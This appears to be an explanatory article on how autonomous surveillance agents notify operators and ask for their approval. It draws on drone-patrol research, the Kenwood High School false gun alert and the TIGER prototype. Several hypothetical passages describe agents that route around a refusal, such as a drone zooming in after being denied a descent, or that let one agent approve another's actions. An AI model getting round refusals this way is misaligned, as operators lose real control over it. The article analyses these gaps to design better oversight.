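# Notification and human authorisation rules for autonomous surveillance agents

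## The surveillance agent, its operator and the rules between them

An autonomous surveillance agent is a machine that watches an area and chooses where to look and what to report, within limits that people set but without anyone steering it from moment to moment. It may be a patrol drone or a network of fixed cameras with software that recognises people and vehicles. Its owners rarely want it to act entirely unsupervised, so they give it rules, called interaction constraints, about when it must inform a person, ask them something or wait for their approval. The operator is the person who receives these notices and answers these requests.

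Such agents are already in use. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allowed the security company Titan Protection to fly patrol drones beyond the operator's line of sight at business properties across the country. Stanley (2025), in *Autonomous Drone Patrols Start to Become a Thing*, describes drones that leave their docks, follow a programmed route and return by themselves, though the FAA still requires a remote pilot in command to oversee the flight. According to the manufacturer Skydio (2026), US Air Forces Central has ordered more than $9 million worth of its docked drones to guard American airbases in the Middle East. Skydio says that a drone takes off within 20 seconds of a sensor alert and streams video to the base's operations centre, and that a single operator can manage several drones. Officials and security experts cited in the Washington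 Examiner's *US military sites deploy drones for security as recruitment fluctuates* (2026) say the drones at US installations are useful for early detection and add to human guards rather than replace them. Peck (2026) reported in September, in *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*, that the Air Force is also looking for AI-controlled swarms to protect its bases.

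### A drone outside a compound

*Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents* (Haije, 2019), a master's thesis written at Radboud University and the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a simple case. A commander has to keep a small, temporary military compound secure. Instead of searching the surrounding area for hostiles in person, the commander assigns the task to a drone.

The drone can fly north, east, south or west, and climb or descend. It has three other actions: *detect* runs object detection on its camera images, *profile* estimates whether a detected entity is a threat, neutral or an ally, and *notify the operator* sends the commander an update on what it has found. A plan is a sequence of these actions that completes the task. In Haije's example plan, the drone flies 250 metres in one direction, detects, profiles whatever it has detected, notifies the commander of any threats,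 and repeats the loop for the other three directions.

This makes the drone an agent in the usual computer-science sense, which Haije takes from earlier work: it acts autonomously, reacts to its environment, pursues a goal, and can communicate to some extent with people or other agents. Interaction constraints determine when the drone must communicate and what it may do in the meantime.

van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), also at TNO, work with a close relative of this case, in which a swarm of drones patrols around a small temporary base. In normal conditions the drones select their own sensors, coordinate their own flight paths and choose what to send to the base commander. The commander therefore has little to do, and also knows little about what is going on outside. When the drones detect an anomaly or meet a situation they cannot handle, the commander has to get back into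 the picture fast and decide what happens next. That is an awkward position for a human being. The arrangement saves attention for most of the shift and then demands a great deal of it at once, from someone who has not been following events.

### What the detector gets wrong

Any rule that starts from a detection is subject to the detector's errors. An object detector marks the regions of an image in which it finds something and gives each region a class, such as "person" or "vehicle", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. On commercial security drones, onboard software of this kind picks out people and vehicles and identifies abnormal movement, according to *Smart Surveillance*, a trade-press article from Vision Systems Design.

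Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a detection counts. Suppose the camera catches a figure at dusk and the detector returns "person, 0.55". With a threshold of 0.5, the drone treats the figure as a person and the rules about persons apply. If the threshold is 0.6, the drone flies on as if nobody were there. The lower threshold produces a false alarm, a detection of something that is not there, if the figure was a bush. If it was a man, the higher threshold produces a miss, a failure to detect something that is there. For the same detector and images, lowering the threshold can only add false alarms and remove misses, and raising it does the reverse.

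Profiling adds a second source of error. The detector may correctly detect a person by the fence, and the profile may still wrongly classify that person as hostile. A commander who asks to be notified of "any threats" depends on both steps, while one who asks to be notified of "any persons" depends only on detection but gets many more notifications.

A rule's trigger is the condition that brings it into force. For the rule "notify a human when an object of type X is detected", the trigger is the detector's output, so the rule may not take effect even when X is in plain view. If the detector misses an intruder, the drone sends no notice and no request for approval. To the commander, this looks the same as a night with no intruder, and answering the drone's other messages carefully does not make up for the missing one.

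### Rules with a person in them and rules without

Haije lists the kinds of rule, or constraint, that the commander can impose on the drone. The table below follows the thesis, except for the last column, which shows whether a person has any role once the patrol has started.

| Type of constraint | What it fixes | Example | Person involved during the patrol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited action | An action, everywhere | No use of the flashlight | No |
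| | An action towards a given object | No landing on a person | No |
| | An action in a given area | No landing on water | No |
| Agent parameter | A setting of an action | Maximum speed 10 km/h | No |
| General task constraint | Allowed area | Within 200 m of the compound | No |
| | Time | At most 1 hour | No |
| | Focus | Concentrate on key terrain | No |
| | Resources | May pass subtasks to a number of other drones | No |
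| User interaction constraint | Notification obligation | Notify a human when an object of type X is detected | Yes, as recipient |
| | Request for user input | Action *a* requires human authorisation | Yes, and the drone needs an answer |
| High-level constraint | Several settings at once | "Visibility", which sets both altitude and speed | No |

Most of the rules in the table restrict the drone without involving anyone after the commander has set them. The 200-metre limit, for example, applies whether or not the commander is watching the screen. These rules do reduce how much the drone can search, since it leaves ground beyond the limit unsearched and covers less ground when it flies slowly.

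The two interaction constraints do make such a claim, in different ways. A notification duty requires the drone to notify the operator, an action it already has, when a trigger occurs. The drone sends its message and carries on, which takes the commander's attention and whatever time the drone spends composing and sending. An authorisation requirement forbids a stated action until a person has approved it. The drone's next step then depends on a reply that may come late or not at all. Its plan needs one continuation if the person approves and another if they refuse, and somebody has to decide beforehand what the drone does if the commander doesn't reply. The drone in the thesis could not carry out such a rule with the actions Haije lists, because it can report but has no action for asking or waiting.

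Haije puts authorisation under the heading "request user input", which covers more than approval. A drone might also request a decision on which of two vehicles to follow. The commander then chooses between courses of action, which takes a different kind of judgement from approving or rejecting one the drone has already selected.

van Diggelen and colleagues sort rules along another line. They distinguish obligations, which state what an agent must do in a given context, from prohibitions, which state what it may not do. One of their examples is an obligation on a ground vehicle to notify a human worker when it detects a potentially hostile target; another is a prohibition on a drone's flying above the village. A notification duty is plainly an obligation. An authorisation requirement is best understood as a prohibition with a key, and the operator holds the key.

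The two TNO texts disagree about what such rules do to an agent's autonomy. Haije treats autonomy and directability (a person's ability to influence or control the agent's behaviour) as inversely related. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that agreed rules allow people to direct an agent without compromising its autonomy. Part of the disagreement is over the word "autonomy", which Haije uses for how far the agent controls its own behaviour, while van Diggelen and colleagues mean that nobody interferes with its internal reasoning. Neither position fits the table very well. A duty to report barely restricts the drone's movement, while a duty to wait for approval can stop it. How much control a person gains can't be inferred from how much freedom the drone loses, and has to be worked out for each rule.

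### The marketplace

Haije then applies the rules to a scenario in which the compound stands in a hostile, unsecured urban area and the weather is clear. The commander wants the drone to be cautious and imposes two constraints: it must stay within 200 metres of the compound and send a notification for every entity it detects. The drone's software already sets a third constraint for urban areas, a minimum height of 15 metres over people. The area limit causes no problems. It rules out the example plan if its 250-metre legs start at the compound, but still allows plans with shorter legs.

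Then the drone comes to a marketplace, where it detects a large number of people. The notification rule makes no exception for shoppers, so the commander receives hundreds of notices. The patrol also becomes very slow, because the drone has to profile and report every person it detects. All of this happens with the drone working correctly and following the rule exactly.

The commander changes the rule so that the drone sends one notice per group of people and profiles only one person in each group, which saves computing time. Angered by the flood of messages, the commander also adds a very strict time limit. The drone will now never fly some patrols that the commander would have found perfectly acceptable, because they would run slightly over the limit.

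To say what went wrong in each case, Haije compares sets of plans. Take all the plans that would complete the task in the given circumstances. Some of these complete it in the way the commander wants; call this set of intended plans *I*. Some comply with every rule the drone has; call this set of permitted plans *R*. (Haije describes the second set as the plans that the agent believes to match the human's intention, but compliance with the task description and the rules is the only test a plan has to pass.) A plan in both sets is a desired plan. The two kinds of failure are then:

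- an underconstrained plan is in *R* but not in *I*: the rules permit it and the commander does not want it;
- an overconstrained plan is in *I* but not in *R*: the commander would have been content with it and the rules exclude it.

Haije diagnoses the patrol that overwhelmed the commander with notices as underconstrained and the patrol that would have finished a little late as overconstrained. Haije does not go further, but by the same definitions the original notification rule had both faults. It allowed the excessive notices, and it ruled out the plan the commander turned out to want, one notice per group, because that plan does not report every entity. The usual remedy for an underconstrained agent is to add a rule, but here that would have made things worse. With a cap of ten notices per patrol added to the duty to report every entity, the drone would have had no permitted way to search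 the marketplace, so the commander had to replace the original rule.

Haije states the goal as *R* ⊂ *I*, meaning that every permitted plan is an intended one. This condition excludes underconstrained plans but not overconstrained ones, so a commander could satisfy it by forbidding everything except one acceptable route. This is a serious gap for a surveillance drone because overconstrained plans are harder to notice. The drone eventually flies an underconstrained plan, and the commander sees the result. This may take a while, as in Haije's example of a loosely constrained agent that may execute a desired plan nine times out of ten and an unwanted one the tenth. The drone never flies an overconstrained plan, so the commander sees no sign that the time limit ruled out a good patrol.

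Writing better rules at the outset is hard, Haije argues, because the number of rules grows rapidly in a complex environment and people often do not know exactly what they want until they face a situation. The commander's first rule might have worked well for months in a desert, where any detected person is notable. Haije's thesis later describes a small pilot on whether software can learn which rules a person wants in which circumstances.

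The second rule also has a weakness. If a hostile stands among a group of shoppers and the drone profiles someone else in the group, the commander receives a single reassuring notice about the whole group. The change freed the commander's attention and restored the drone's speed, but it made the check on the people in the square less thorough. Haije notes that a drone with better hardware could have profiled everyone, but the commander would still have had no more time to read the notices. If the commander had required approval before each profile instead of a notice after it, the drone would have stopped hundreds of times to wait for an answer.

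Haije wants such rules to serve meaningful human control, which means that a person can make informed choices in time to influence the system. The commander in the marketplace had more information than anyone could use, and a patrol too slow to help much. Notification rules can range from reporting everything to reporting nothing, and authorisation rules from asking every time to never asking. How much oversight does each rule provide, and how much does it slow the response and take up the operator's attention?

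## The duty to notify

Haije's sample rule, "notify a human when an object of type X is detected", leaves out most of what a programmer would need to build it. It doesn't specify which human to notify, how soon, or whether an intruder who walks past twice counts twice. The commander at the marketplace received hundreds of notices because nobody had settled details like these beforehand.

A complete notification duty has nine parts. The right-hand column gives an invented version for the drone at the compound.

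| Part | What the author of the rule decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the duty | A new detection within 200 metres of the compound |
| Object class | Which kinds of thing count | Persons and vehicles |
| Confidence threshold | The lowest score that counts | 0.6 |
| Recipient | Who gets the notice, and in what role | The commander, who decides what to do |
| Content | What the notice contains | Class, score, place, time of detection, image |
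| Deadline | How late the notice may arrive | 5 seconds after detection |
| Grouping | Which detections make up one event | All detections of the same person within 2 minutes |
| Acknowledgement | What counts as receipt, and what follows silence | A tap on the screen; after 30 seconds the drone also alerts the gate guard |
| Withdrawal | Who may correct or cancel a notice, and who must learn of it | The commander; everyone who received the original |

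The agent must notify the recipient when the detector returns a listed class with a score at or above the threshold, unless an earlier notice covers the same event. If the detector returns this result at time *t* and the deadline is *d*, the agent must get the stated content to the recipient by *t* + *d*. The agent continues its task in the meantime.

Public warning systems get both content and recipients wrong, even though these look like the easy parts of notification. In May 2026 police in Austin, Texas, told nearly 52,000 residents to shelter in place because of a "dangerous violent person with warrants". According to KEDT's *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts* (2026), the message included a link but did not mention Austin, and some residents took it for spam. Denver7's *Denver announces changes to city-wide alert system* reports that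 the city broadcast a shelter-in-place alert far beyond the one neighbourhood it was meant for, and now requires at least three approvals for a localised alert. The extra approvals should catch some misdirected alerts but also delay correct ones.

### Logs, reports and requests

Logging and periodic reporting resemble a notification duty. A log has no recipient and no deadline. The drone writes each detection to a file, which may go unread until somebody has a reason to open it. In periodic reporting, the drone reports at fixed intervals, such as every ten minutes, whether or not it has found anything.

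Unlike a missing notice, a missing periodic report is itself a warning. ZeroEyes, which sells gun detection for security cameras, said in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the screens in its operations centre "stay absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. Staff would presumably see the same blank screens if a camera had failed, unless some other signal confirmed that it was working. A surveillance agent therefore needs to report regularly that it is working, as well as send notices.

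After sending a request for approval, unlike a notice, the agent waits for a response. One message can be a request to one person and a notice to another, as in the Baltimore County case below.

### Hard cases

Suppose a man crosses a car park in view of three cameras for 20 seconds, and the software analyses five frames a second from each. A rule that requires a notice for every detection would produce 300 notices about one man. One notice per camera would produce three, and one per person would produce a single notice, provided the software can tell that all three cameras show the same man. If it mistakes him for two people, the operator gets an extra notice, but if it confuses him with a second man, the operator isn't notified about the second man. Missing someone is the worse mistake at most sites, so the rule should group detections only when the match is strong and accept some duplicate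 notices.

Haije's commander settled on one notice per group, but the people in a group can change. If ten people leave a square and ten others arrive, the head count stays the same, though a third of the faces may be new. The rule has to define a new event as a change in number, a new arrival, or only the presence of someone the drone profiles as a threat. I know of no neutral choice, since each option leaves some changes unreported.

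An object that fits no class may not trigger the duty to notify. A detector with a fixed list of classes returns either nothing or the nearest class on the list, and a duty to report persons and vehicles does not cover a crawling robot. In van Diggelen and colleagues' scenario, drones involve the commander whenever they detect an anomaly. A notification duty can similarly cover anything that moves and scores low on every class, though this will also cause false alarms from objects such as flapping tarpaulins.

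When the radio link fails, the drone cannot meet its notification deadline. The rule can still require it to store the notice, keep trying to send it, and include the original time of detection, so that the commander does not mistake a twenty-minute-old sighting for a fresh one. The rule can also name a second recipient. When an outage took out their phone, internet and dispatch systems in October 2026, Oakland's police similarly moved emergency calls to the county sheriff's office temporarily, according to *Calif. Police Department Restricts Responses After 911, Dispatch Systems Go Down* (2026).

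A notice may arrive and go unread. Whether the agent has then done its duty depends on whether the rule requires it to send the notice, deliver it or obtain an acknowledgement. The agent can satisfy a rule about sending even when the radio is broken, and a rule about delivery even when the recipient's phone is in a locker. An acknowledgement is better evidence that someone has read the notice, but the agent cannot make anyone give one. It can only repeat the notice or try someone else. KEDT reports that Texas's alerts for missing children generally make a phone vibrate and blare until its owner acknowledges them. The owner may do so just to stop the noise, so even an acknowledgement doesn't prove that they read the message.

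The last case is a notice with a wrong description. A Houston woman's home camera sent her a message at work that her neighbour's house was on fire. She played the video and saw brake lights. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* collects more examples, including a raccoon that a camera reported as a bear. In each case something had appeared in view, so a rule triggered by movement would have worked as intended even though the content misled the recipient. The video let the woman correct the error, which is a good reason to include an image in every notice. But including an image does not cause a mistaken notice to be withdrawn. Software that misreads brake lights as flames usually has no way to detect the error, so a person or another sensor has to start the correction.

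A description can also be accurate but useless. One man tested his camera by wearing a horror-film clown mask on his porch, and the alert reported only that a person was standing there and looking around.

### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a ride home from football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The school system uses Omnilert, a product that searches images from existing security cameras for guns, and it raised an alert.

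According to the *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety should review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". The school's principal therefore received the alert as a notice and was not expected to decide whether it was valid.

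The Baltimore Banner reports that the Maryland Inspector General for Education investigated and counted fifteen recipients of the Kenwood alert, ten of them from the police department. In practice, therefore, police staff had the alert before the school system's reviewers had decided whether to involve the police.

By the school system's timeline, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two of the system's safety officials and a police department representative reviewed and cancelled it at 7:05–7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the students' later complaint puts the dispatch at 7:21, about 15 minutes after the cancellation.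 The students say that at least six police cars came and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun.

The Inspector General's findings, as the Banner reports them, fit this sequence and help to explain the gap in the middle. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General wrote that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who by then had cleared the grounds. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reads as though the safety department cancelled the alert after the search, but the school system's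 timeline and the students' complaint both put the cancellation first.

According to the investigators, the software also did not mistake the crisp packet itself for a gun, as the well-known version of the story has it, but reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Omnilert had blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. The students allege that the alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating and that Omnilert's own monitoring team reviewed and approved the image before it reached the school system. If so, Omnilert's team approved a false alert and the next human check caught it, all within about two minutes.

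False alarms were routine. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as a false-positive rate of 99 per cent. That is a stronger claim, because an alert about a toy gun, or a real gun on an officer's belt, might also need no police response.

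The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal and police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the schools from using Omnilert until training and protocols improve. The school system and the police declined to comment for WMAR-2 News's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, and Omnilert said it would respond in court. As of the November reports, no court had ruled on the allegations.

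### Which part failed

Officials and the vendor at first said that the system had worked. The superintendent said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. Omnilert said that the event "was marked as resolved in our system" within moments and that its involvement ended there. Both statements may be true, because an event can be marked as resolved in a vendor's database while a principal still has a picture of it on their phone.

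The first failure was in withdrawing the alert. The reviewers quickly reached the right decision, and an automatic cancellation notice went to everyone who had received the alert. But the notice arrived as a separate text, and recipients could still open the original alert, with its link to the video, and believe it. The students allege that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the resource officer, who forwarded it. Someone who receives a screenshot cannot tell from it whether the alert has been cancelled, and the cancellation notice goes only to the alert's original recipients. According to WMAR-2 News, the Inspector General raised a wider version of this problem, which is that the school system loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

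The school system emphasised training as the explanation, and its training record is poor. Investigators were told that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. They also found that the school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. But poor training is only part of the explanation. Administrators are supposed to contact central safety staff directly about an alert, and the principal says she tried to. Training might have taught her to check for a cancellation first, but it would not have got anyone to answer the phone.

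The remaining candidate is the delegation of authority. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a blog post and so a weaker source, reports that the Inspector General identified a failure in the school's process for delegating authority. The facts at least partly support this. Officially, only the safety department could turn an alert into a police response, but in practice the principal could do so by messaging one officer. None of the published accounts mentions a step at which the precinct checked whether the safety department had validated the alert.

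How much weight this deserves depends on a disputed fact. The students' suit, as WMAR-2 News describes it, alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation. If she did, the cancellation reached her and the failure was one of authority. The Inspector General reports that she had not seen it. That account comes from an investigation but rests partly on her word, and no court has yet tested either version. The students' own evidence may help her. They quote a joking text in which she thanked the resource officer "for checking", which sounds more as if she had thought there was something to check.

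On the present evidence, the missed cancellation set off the police response, and the loose delegation of authority let it continue. The most useful fix is to require dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. The cancellation would then have taken effect whether the principal had missed it or ignored it.

Omnilert's lesson that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" goes too far if it means that nobody may raise the matter again. Reviewers can cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who has seen the gun herself must be free to call the police. She should also tell them that reviewers looked and disagreed.

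The Inspector General recommended that the safety department review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that executive staff and police train twice a year. The school system has accepted the recommendations. The app is most useful when an alert is withdrawn, because it can show the alert's current status, whereas a text still shows the original message.

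Making withdrawals more forceful is also risky, because recipients may think they cover threats that are still active. During a storm on 17 April, residents of Belton, Missouri, received a message at 5:21 p.m. that a tornado warning was no longer in effect, but a tornado was on the ground from 5:19 to 5:24. The county's emergency services board found after a review that the warning had ended for the original area but other areas were still under warning, and that some residents received an all-clear while those other warnings were active. Gamboa reports in *Cass County Emergency Services Board makes adjustments to weather alerts* that the board has since stopped sending all-clears automatically. A withdrawal is itself a notice, so it needs a trigger, a recipient and a stated scope as much as the original did. A patrol drone can safely send "threat at the north fence cancelled" while a second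 man is at the south fence, but "threat cancelled" would wrongly imply that the south fence is clear too.

### What a notice achieves without a power to stop

Notices are useful even if the commander of the compound cannot halt the drone directly. The commander learns from them what is outside, so the guards can prepare. The notices also leave a record, which is how officials could reconstruct the evening at Kenwood to the minute. And once notified, the commander may be able to intervene in another way, such as by radioing the gate.

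That chance exists only if there is time for it:

time to deliver + time to read + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds. Omnilert's gun detection system was running at the school but sent no alert, because the gun did not come into view of any camera with detection switched on. Undark reports a claimed time of under five seconds for systems of this kind to capture an image, have someone validate it and send officers. At that speed, if a camera had caught the gun as the student began to fire, officers would have had about 12 seconds to arrive before the shooting ended.

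This leads to the objection that informing someone who cannot act in time is not oversight at all. By Haije's standard of meaningful human control, the objection is right about that act, but it is less convincing if the agent will do the same thing again. The commander at the marketplace could do nothing about the notices that had already arrived, but they led to a different rule for the rest of the patrol. A late notice can therefore give people control over an agent's later behaviour, which is useful if they can repair the first mistake but of little help if that mistake brings armed police.

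Notices can also expose people to blame for events they have little control over. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says ten other officers had identified the object as a bag of chips, and he asked why they did not tell those responding. That is a fair question for a police department, but no published account of the procedure describes anything those ten were supposed to do with a cancelled alert, and each could reasonably have assumed that the matter was closed.

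The principal, by contrast, had no power to validate or cancel the alert, and the school system classed the notices she received as for awareness only. But she had a phone and an image that seemed to show a student with a gun.

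## Requests for input and required authorisation

An authorisation requirement gives the operator the formal say that the principal at Kenwood High School lacked. A consultation requirement goes further and makes the decision the operator's. In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) described both kinds of rule for agents that gather intelligence, and built a prototype that enforces the authorisation rules.

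### Permission and consultation in TIGER

Myers and Morley, at the California research institute SRI International, developed TIGER, a prototype that gathered information after a simulated hurricane in Central America. Each truck and helicopter had its own software agent, and a coordinator agent assigned these agents tasks such as checking roads and bridges or finding out what supplies a town needed. One human supervisor oversaw the operation but could not direct each vehicle because too much was going on. The agents therefore had to be able to do all the work alone, but the rules reserved certain choices for the supervisor.

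Myers and Morley call an authorisation requirement a permission requirement. Their example is "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3", where priorities run from 0 to 10. When the agent decides it would be better to abandon such a survey, it asks the supervisor, who answers yes or no. One of their consultation requirements has the agent ask the supervisor to choose locations for staging bases. Consultation can also cover the choice of action, such as what to do after a survey fails.

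Both kinds of rule begin with an agent context, which describes when the rule applies. The context can refer to what the agent believes about the world, the goal or event it is responding to, and what it is already doing. A permission requirement then describes the actions that need approval, and a consultation requirement names the decision that goes to the supervisor. For the drone at the compound, the two might look like this:

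| Part | Permission requirement | Consultation requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent context | The drone is responding to a detection outside the fence | The drone is in radio contact and two vehicles are leaving in different directions |
| What the rule covers | Any plan that includes descending over a person | Which vehicle to follow |
| What the commander sends back | Yes or no | One of the vehicles |

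TIGER recognises the actions in a rule by their labels. Its designers tagged each plan for managing tasks with one or more of six features: ignore, register, adopt, abandon, postpone and transfer. A rule about abandoning surveys therefore catches the plans that carry the "abandon" tag and no others. When something happens, the agent goes through the following cycle:

1. It finds all the plans that fit the new goal or event and whose preconditions hold.
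2. It ranks them and selects the best one.
3. It checks the selected plan against the permission requirements. If none applies, it carries out the plan.
4. If one applies, it asks the supervisor, and carries out the plan if the supervisor approves.
5. If the supervisor refuses, it takes the next plan in the ranking and returns to step 3. It stops when it finds a plan it may carry out or has none left.

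TIGER is evidence that an agent can follow such rules while it works. Myers and Morley report no trials with human supervisors, so TIGER provides little evidence about whether the rules help the person who has to answer the agent's requests.

TIGER's agents may do anything that no rule restricts. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, a guide to permissions for software agents, recommends the opposite default, where agents start with no permissions and receive only those their task requires. The difference matters most when someone forgets to write a rule. TIGER's default could then let a drone do something nobody approved, while OpenFGA's could stop it from doing something harmless. A patrol drone probably needs freedom to fly and detect within its area, but a default ban on anything that directly affects people outside, such as calling the police.

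### After a refusal

Step 5 is the weak point of the cycle. Suppose a helicopter is surveying a town, a priority 5 task, when its agent learns of a medical emergency elsewhere. The agent ranks three plans: abandon the survey and go, postpone the survey and go, or hand the survey back to the coordinator and go. The actions come from TIGER, but the ranking is invented for this example. The agent asks for permission to abandon the survey, and the supervisor refuses. The next plan is tagged "postpone", which the permission rule does not cover, so the helicopter leaves at once without asking again.

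Whether this is a good result depends on why the supervisor said no. A postponement would satisfy a supervisor who only wanted to keep the survey from being dropped for good, but not one who needed it that afternoon. TIGER treats both refusals alike because a bare "no" doesn't include the supervisor's reason.

Suppose a surveillance drone asks the commander of a compound for permission to descend to 20 metres to photograph a man at the fence, and the commander refuses. The drone stays at 60 metres and takes the same photograph with a zoom lens. This is a sensible alternative if the commander was worried about a collision. But if the commander did not want close-up pictures of a bystander, the drone has defeated the purpose of the refusal without breaking any of its rules.

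Widening the rule to cover postponing, transferring and zooming catches these cases, but the agent then asks about each plan in turn, and a supervisor who has refused two may accept the third mainly to end the questions. If the supervisor refuses them all, the agent has no plan left, which may be the worst outcome for the person with the medical emergency.

One remedy is to let the commander forbid a result instead of an action, for example "no close-up images of this man". The drone would then have to predict which of its plans lead to that result, which is much harder than matching tags. Myers and Morley describe a related limit in TIGER, which detects a conflict between a supervisor's preferences "do P" and "don't do P" but does not detect conflicts that arise only from the later effects of two plans.

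Another remedy is to follow a refusal with a consultation. The 2025 essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a research agent that proposes a format for its report and, if the user rejects it, offers others to choose from. A drone could similarly show the commander its remaining options, including doing nothing. This is the better default for surveillance. It takes more of the commander's time, but a commander who has just refused a request is already looking at the case, so the second question should take less time than the first. The drone can still move automatically to the next plan, as TIGER does, when the commander's reason for refusing hardly matters, such as when choosing between two routes home.

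### What an approval covers

Approvals, like refusals, can be ambiguous. The following approval leaves little to interpretation: "The duty officer permits drone 2 to descend to 20 metres over the white van at the north gate, once, within the next five minutes, and may cancel this until the descent begins." For every authorisation requirement, someone has to settle each of these details, either in the rule or in the individual approval.

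The rule must first state who may approve. Keeper's *Agentic Access Policy*, the documentation of a commercial security product, distinguishes approval by the person using a computer from approval by an administrator. At a guarded site, the corresponding people might be the guard on shift, who can see what is happening, and the security manager, who knows what the site's licence and insurance allow. A rule can require approval from both, but this lengthens the wait. If the approver must be human, the rule should state this too. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows an agent's "user" to be another AI agent, so a rule that requires only user approval could let one agent approve another's actions.

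An approval may cover one act, a class of acts or a whole plan. The commander might permit this descent, any descent over a vehicle tonight, or the entire patrol, including all its descents. A broader approval reduces the number of requests, but it also covers cases the commander hasn't seen. The commander then has to predict what the drone will meet for the rest of the night, rather than look at an image and judge one van.

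Even a broad approval needs a target and parameters. OpenFGA's guide gives the example of letting an agent create a ticket in one named project instead of all projects. Physical targets are harder to name than projects because they move and resemble each other. If the white van drives off and another white van parks in its place, the approval should not cover the second van. The approval should therefore refer to the particular object the drone has been tracking, and lapse if the drone loses track of it. The approval should also specify the height, since a commander who agreed to 20 metres has not agreed to five.

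Approvals also go out of date. Keeper's product has an option not to ask again about the same activity for a set number of hours. Such a time limit is easy to enforce, but the approval may outlast the facts it was based on. Suppose the commander permits low flights over an empty car park from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., and the first staff arrive at 7 a.m. The commander could add that the approval ends when the drone detects a person there. The time limit should stay because the detector may miss someone.

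The rule should state who can revoke an approval and up to what point. The commander can call off a descent halfway down if the drone can safely climb again, but cannot take back a message once police have been sent to the gate in response. Revocation also has to reach the drone, so if the radio may fail, a short approval that the commander renews is safer than a long one that the commander would have to cancel.

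In a team of drones, an approval must also specify which drone it applies to. In a system that Baxter and Horn of QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, described in 2005, software agents organise several uncrewed aircraft to carry out a task set by a single operator, who keeps authority over critical decisions. Suppose drone 2 receives permission to descend over the van but has to fly home to recharge, and drone 3 takes over. Drone 3 could reasonably inherit the permission if it can confirm that it is looking at the same van. But if the commander agreed because drone 2 is small and quiet, the permission should not pass to a larger aircraft. TIGER's "transfer" action also raises the question of whether an approval passes on with the task, since an agent can hand back a task for which it has already obtained approval.

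### One approval for a whole campaign

A person can approve an agent's whole plan once, as in a recent chemistry experiment. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent built on a language model choose which samples to measure on a laboratory instrument, and in what order. The samples came from 28 small wells on a plate, each with a different chemical mixture. Before the agent started, a researcher approved the aim of the campaign, the measure of success, the method, the volume of each injection into the instrument, the wells the agent could use and the maximum number of injections. The researcher also had to switch on agent execution with a separate control. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements.

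This saved the researchers from answering many requests. The longest period without a message from a researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Software outside the agent's control checked every submission, and it refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests during the campaign. The agent made one of these requests before the researcher had switched on execution. The others were refused or deferred for reasons such as a busy instrument or a well already in the queue. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method, so the campaign is better evidence that the checks work in ordinary use than that they would stop an agent that tried to exceed its limits.

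People bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's record. This did no harm, because the researcher wanted the change and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But if someone can change a limit outside the approval step, the limit does not protect against changes the approver does not want. People who approve long patrols will also change their minds, so the system needs a way to approve amendments.

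The researcher could revoke the agent's power to act at any time, and this would take effect before the agent's next action that would change anything in the laboratory. An emergency stop would refuse all further submissions until someone released it. Neither control interrupts an injection already running. Liu and colleagues did not use the emergency stop in the physical campaign, so its behaviour there is known only from its design.

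The number of injections approved may also have changed how the agent worked. In simulated campaigns the team later ran with the stored measurements, an agent with few injections looked for promising wells and typically measured the best one around its seventh injection. When it had 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection. Liu and colleagues ran only one campaign with 28, so this could be chance. If the pattern is real, a commander who approves 50 inspections to leave a generous margin might get a less selective patrol than one who approves ten.

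### When nobody answers

If a request goes unanswered, the agent can hold (not take the action), proceed, or pass the request to someone else. That person needs the authority to approve the request and enough information to judge it. Passing it on only postpones the choice between holding and proceeding, because the list of people eventually runs out.

Management by consent and management by exception differ in how they treat silence. Suppose the agent sends its request at time *t* and allows a period *w* for an answer:

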